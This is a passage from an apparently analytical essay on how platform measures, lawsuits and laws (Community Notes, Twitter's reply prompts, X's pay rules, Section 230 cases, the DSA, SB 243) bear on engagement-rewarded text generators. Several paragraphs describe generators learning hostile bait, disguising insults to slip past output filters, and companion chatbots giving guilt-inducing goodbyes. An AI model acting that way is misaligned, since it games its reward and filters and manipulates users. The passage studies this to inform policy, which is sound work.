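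A bridging reward for a generator would count a draft as successful only if readers from opposing groups approved of it. Training on the Reddit votes that Scott and Roberts used mostly reduced sycophancy or left it low, which hints that a broad audience helps. But members of one subreddit may all share the same opinions, so those votes are not a bridging reward. Simulated readers would make the reward inexpensive, but they can be more extreme than the people they imitate, so they might misjudge what the two sides can accept.

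X already uses bridging to choose fact-checks. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if it gets enough support from raters who have tended to disagree in the past, so popularity with one side isn't enough.

Notes that pass this test still make people angry. In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2025), Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues examined 2,225,260 replies to 1,841 posts that received notes in the four months after the system's full launch in December 2022. They looked for a sudden change in the replies when each note appeared, to separate the note's effect from gradual trends. Moral outrage rose by 16.0%, anger by 13.2% and disgust by 4.7%. The increases were larger for political posts.

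Chuai and colleagues checked a sample of the replies by hand and concluded that they were mostly aimed at the misleading post or its author, though some of the anger could have come from partisans who resented the note. People have good reason to be angry when they learn that someone has misled them, so a rise in outrage doesn't always mean that a change has failed.

The 16% figure describes the tone of the average reply, not total outrage. If a note also reduced the number of replies by more than about 14%, total outrage would fall. But if the number of replies stayed the same, a generator rewarded on replies would get the same reward after a note exposed its post as false, because replies from readers angry about the falsehood would count as much as replies from readers who believed it.

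## Warnings, delays, removal and pay rules

Platforms can also ask people to reconsider hostile posts before publishing them, stop paying for bait, or remove dares, all without changing how they rank posts. Courts and legislators can hold platforms responsible for harm. Whether a measure would work on machine-written text depends mostly on who has to respond to it. A request to reconsider would not affect a program that posts automatically, but it may affect the people who share the program's text, and the company behind the program can lose a lawsuit.

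### Asking people to reconsider a reply

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when a user tried to send a reply that its software rated as probably offensive. The prompt displayed the reply and let the user send, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the six-week experiment, which randomly assigned 219,052 users to see the prompt or not. All three authors worked for Twitter at the time. For 95% of the replies the software flagged in an earlier check, most raters agreed that the reply was toxic.

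The table shows outcomes per 100 replies that triggered the prompt. The split between kinds of edit is an estimate from a sample of 100 edited replies.

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent as written | 69 |
| Deleted | 9 |
| Edited to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited, but just as offensive | 13 |
| Edited to be more offensive | 1 |

Many of the edits that made no difference left the text essentially unchanged or put asterisks in a swear word.

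Users who saw the prompt sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies over the six weeks, 6.4% fewer than the comparison group's 6.20, with no clear change in their total number of replies. The reduction is smaller than the table might suggest because most offensive replies never triggered the prompt. The comparison group wrote an average of only 2.06 replies that qualified for it. A limit of two prompts per user per day may explain part of the gap between 2.06 and 6.20.

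The prompt also seems to have changed what people wrote later. The number of users who wrote at least five qualifying replies was 12.9% lower in the prompted group. But users deleted 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after, so a permanent prompt might be less effective than a six-week test.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that a short delay reduces insults slightly. It is weaker evidence about moral outrage, much of which would not have triggered the prompt because Twitter's software screened for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The test also covered only replies to other users.

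A similar prompt could still affect people who publish text that a model drafted for them, as many LinkedIn users do. If a program posts the text automatically, the closest equivalent is an output filter that checks each draft and blocks or rewrites those it rejects. The generator can't bypass this filter, whereas Twitter's users could ignore the prompt and usually did.

A filter can also change what the generator learns, if a blocked draft earns no reward. If hostile drafts average 10 likes and calm ones 6, a filter that blocks 30% of hostile drafts lowers their average reward to 7, so training still favours them. Blocking 60% lowers it to 4, and training then favours calm drafts. But the generator may learn to disguise its insults, as some Twitter users did with asterisks.

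### Asking people to open an article first

In June 2020, Twitter began asking some users whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it. Wagner's *Read before you RT* (2020) reported that the aim was to discourage misinformation and encourage more thoughtful discussion. That September, Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting had risen by 33% (Neowin, *Twitter's experiment to get more people to read articles before tweeting worked*, 2020). Some then decided not to retweet. The Star's *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it* (2020) reported that Twitter planned to introduce the prompt worldwide.

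The announcement gave no starting rate, so the size of the change is hard to judge. A 40% increase could mean that people opened 7% of articles instead of 5%, or 70% instead of 50%, and they may not have read the articles they opened. Twitter also didn't say how many people decided against retweeting, or whether the prompt reduced the spread of false stories.

This prompt works on the person sharing a post, so it doesn't matter whether a human or a machine wrote the headline. It could help against a generator rewarded on shares, because readers who open the article may notice that the headline misrepresents it. But a generator rewarded on clicks would benefit, since the prompt sends people to the article whether or not the headline is accurate.

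### Paying creators

X shares revenue with some users, which gives them a financial reason to seek engagement as well as a social one. In July 2026, Nikita Bier announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their place in the programme, and that X's policy team would consider suspending the account. Bier's example of soliciting was "I'll follow everyone who replies". In *X updates its engagement bait detection*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that X uses Grok to find violations and that Bier described it as more effective than before. But Bier published no error rate or count of excluded accounts.

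The rule applies to the account, so it covers machine-written posts as long as the account's owner wants to be paid. Whether it changes what a generator learns depends on the reward. The owner's loss of income would not affect a generator trained on likes. Even a generator trained on revenue might learn to write bait if each post's reward arrives before any punishment does. Suppose an account earns $100 a month, and bait would add $20. Losing a year's pay would cost about $1,200, so even a 2% monthly chance of exclusion would cost about $24 a month on average, more than the bait adds. But training that scores each post on its first day's earnings would count the extra money and not the later loss.

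Owners can also spread the risk across accounts. If X counts violations separately for each account, someone with 100 accounts could ask for replies 200 times without losing an account. Rage bait that doesn't ask for anything still earns money.

X also tries not to pay people for copying. Bier said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle, including viral text posts. He also said that if someone added a watermark or an introduction to another person's upload, X would credit the views to the original uploader. A text generator can reword a viral joke in seconds, so this rule might encourage paraphrasing unless X's software recognises the same joke in different words.

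### Removing dangerous challenges

YouTube made its ban on dangerous challenges more explicit in January 2019, when people were filming themselves doing things blindfolded to imitate the film *Bird Box*. Its examples of banned content included the Tide Pod challenge. TikTok also bans dangerous challenges, and shows safety advice to people who search for some of them. This advice has an advantage over a public warning, because the people who see it were already looking for the challenge.

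In 2021, TikTok published a survey it had commissioned of more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. About 21% of the teenagers had taken part in an online challenge, 2% in one they considered risky and 0.3% in one they considered really dangerous. The last figure is imprecise because it represents at most about 30 people. Teenagers may also underestimate the danger of something they did without getting hurt. Even a small percentage can mean many injuries, since 0.3% of a million teenagers is 3,000.

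The survey also asked about hoaxes such as Momo. Of the teenagers who had seen one, 31% said it had affected them negatively, mostly through their mental health. More than a third of parents said hoaxes were hard to discuss without making their children interested in them. TikTok responded by removing alarmist warnings that treated self-harm hoaxes as real, while allowing posts that tried to correct them. This distinction is sensible because warnings did much to spread the Momo story. But a survey of attitudes can't show whether the policy, or the search page, prevented any injuries.

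Removing a written dare can work whether a person or a text generator wrote it. But the dare is hard to recognise, because blocking a hashtag doesn't stop a generator from describing the same act in new words. A chatbot filter would need to judge whether the suggested act is dangerous, even when the text comes from a warning, as Alexa's electrical dare reportedly did.

### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page recommended to her a video of the Blackout Challenge, a dare that involves self-strangulation. She died after trying it, and her mother sued. A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, part of a 1996 American law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed that decision in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

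The appeals court reasoned that Section 230 protects a platform only from claims about other people's speech. The Supreme Court had recently held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform engages in its own expression, protected by the First Amendment, when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own judgment. The appeals court concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech under Section 230 too. Because Anderson was suing over the recommendation, TikTok could not rely on immunity for the video.

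The court did not find TikTok responsible for Nylah's death. At this stage, it had to assume the facts in the complaint were true. It noted that its answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. Judge Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, would have distinguished between hosting a video, which Section 230 protects, and recommending one that the company knew could be harmful.

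The Third Circuit's reasoning may not apply to a feed that ranks purely by engagement. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open whether algorithms that respond only to users' online behaviour are expressive. The Third Circuit didn't have to decide that question, because TikTok conceded that its algorithm was like those the Supreme Court had considered expressive. If a purely engagement-driven feed isn't the platform's own speech, the platform might keep its immunity because it applies no standards of its own.

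### Later rulings on recommendations

TikTok dropped its appeal to the Supreme Court, as the law professor Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the Third Circuit, and several have disagreed with it. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit by the child of a hate-crime victim because the suit challenged the way Facebook's algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child* (2025)).

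The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) concerned outrage and hatred more directly. Rohingya plaintiffs argued that Facebook had promoted posts according to engagement, and that the resulting attention had encouraged people in Myanmar to write posts inciting violence. Their argument resembles the finding that likes teach people to express more outrage. The court rejected the claim, holding that "matching users with content is publishing conduct" and that the attention came from other users. The plaintiffs also gave no plausible reason to think that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others.

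All three judges nevertheless urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider how broadly it reads Section 230. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman objects that choosing what to promote has always been part of publishing. Goldman also notes that the trial court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs sued too late, so a narrower reading of Section 230 might not help them.

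A judge in New York declined to dismiss most of a lawsuit against TikTok and Meta over the death of Zackery Nazario, a 15-year-old who had climbed onto a moving subway train. The judge distinguished the case from ones about neutral algorithms or recommendations based on a user's own choices, according to Pospis Law's *Section 230 Did Not Bar Claims Against TikTok & Meta* (2025). The companies appealed, and the appeal judges questioned their lawyers closely in February 2026, according to Runyeon's *TikTok Faces Hot Bench In 'Subway Surfing' Death Appeal* (2026). Suits that focus on moderation have been harder to sustain. In December 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed one that blamed defective reporting tools for leaving choking videos online, according to Law360's *BOGARD et al v. TIKTOK INC. et al*.

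### Who is responsible when a model writes the dare

A company whose own model writes a dare would have more trouble using Section 230 as a defense than TikTok did. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of that information. In the Nazario case, the judge refused to treat TikTok and Instagram as co-authors of videos made with their editing tools, because the user chooses which tools to use (Goldman, *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Proceeds Against TikTok and Instagram*). A user who asks a chatbot for something to do hasn't made comparable choices about the answer.

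None of these rulings decides the question, and the facts of a case could matter greatly. Alexa reportedly read out someone else's text in response to a request, which is closer to the kind of search that the Third Circuit left out of its ruling. A company whose model invents a dare has a weaker defence. Even without immunity, a plaintiff would have to show that the company was at fault and that the text caused the injury, and the company might claim First Amendment protection.

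Liability gives the developer a reason to change a generator's reward, test for dares and block them, but it would not change the reward automatically. The incentive is strongest for harms that lawyers can trace to a particular text, such as a child's injury after a dare, and much weaker for outrageous text that makes a million readers slightly angrier.

### Suits about addictive design

Many plaintiffs now try to avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as autoplay and endless scrolling instead of particular posts. They argue that a company can make an app safer without checking what its users write.

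Courts disagree about whether they can separate design from content. After a gunman murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022, survivors and relatives of the victims claimed that addictive platforms had left him isolated and open to radicalisation. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), three of five judges on the New York Appellate Division rejected the claims. They thought it implausible that addictive features, regardless of content, had caused mass murder. The two dissenters accepted that addiction could have made the gunman more susceptible to extremist material.

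The case then went to New York's highest court. *Brief for Office of the New York State Attorney General* (2026) supports the families and argues that algorithms driven by engagement aren't expressive, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them. It takes no position on whether the platforms caused the attack. The Attorney General is also suing several social media companies, so the brief is advocacy rather than a neutral account of the law.

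Other design cases have gone further. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the state's claim that TikTok designed its app to be addictive, according to Insurance Journal's *TikTok Must Face Massachusetts Lawsuit Alleging It Harms Young Users* (2026). *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, Meta owed nearly $950 million in New Mexico, from a $375 million verdict and a $567 million fund for young people's mental health. A Los Angeles jury had also awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. In August, the Ninth Circuit allowed about 2,400 federal suits to continue, but only because the companies had appealed too early, and it did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design.

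These suits give companies more reason to change how long people stay than how angry they become, because a claim that a feed does harm by promoting outrage depends on what the posts say, which raises Section 230 again. A similar suit over a chatbot could challenge a reward for continued conversation without relying on any one reply. The guilt-inducing replies that some companion apps give when users say goodbye might then be evidence of how the reward affects the product.

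### Laws on engagement-driven design

New York has passed a law that will prohibit social media companies from offering minors an "addictive feed" without parental consent. The law defines such a feed as one that uses information about the user to select posts, whatever their tone, so a chronological feed of angry posts doesn't require consent. The law applies to posts that users create or share, so it doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

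Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to public debate, minors and mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, such as changing a recommendation algorithm. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. A risk assessment could cover large volumes of machine-written rage bait, since platforms must consider automated exploitation of their services. But the law doesn't ban rage bait, and a platform can argue that modest measures are enough.

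Britain's Online Safety Act is more specific about dares. It treats as harmful to children any content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt highly likely to cause serious injury. Services that children are likely to use must protect children in at-risk age groups from encountering it. The duty applies to text as well as video, and a warning that repeats the instructions could arguably count as harmful content too.

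The British law also covers posts that users make with automated tools. As passed in 2023, it can treat a bot as a user if the bot interacts with other users' content and the service's provider doesn't control it. The duty can therefore cover a dare posted by an outsider's bot but may not cover one from the platform's own chatbot.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run these chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes simple voice assistants that don't build a continuing relationship with the user, so it probably wouldn't cover the device that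 suggested the electrical dare.

SB 243 doesn't restrict what developers reward, so a company can reward a companion chatbot for return visits during training as long as it provides the required disclosures, reminders and safeguards. An earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.
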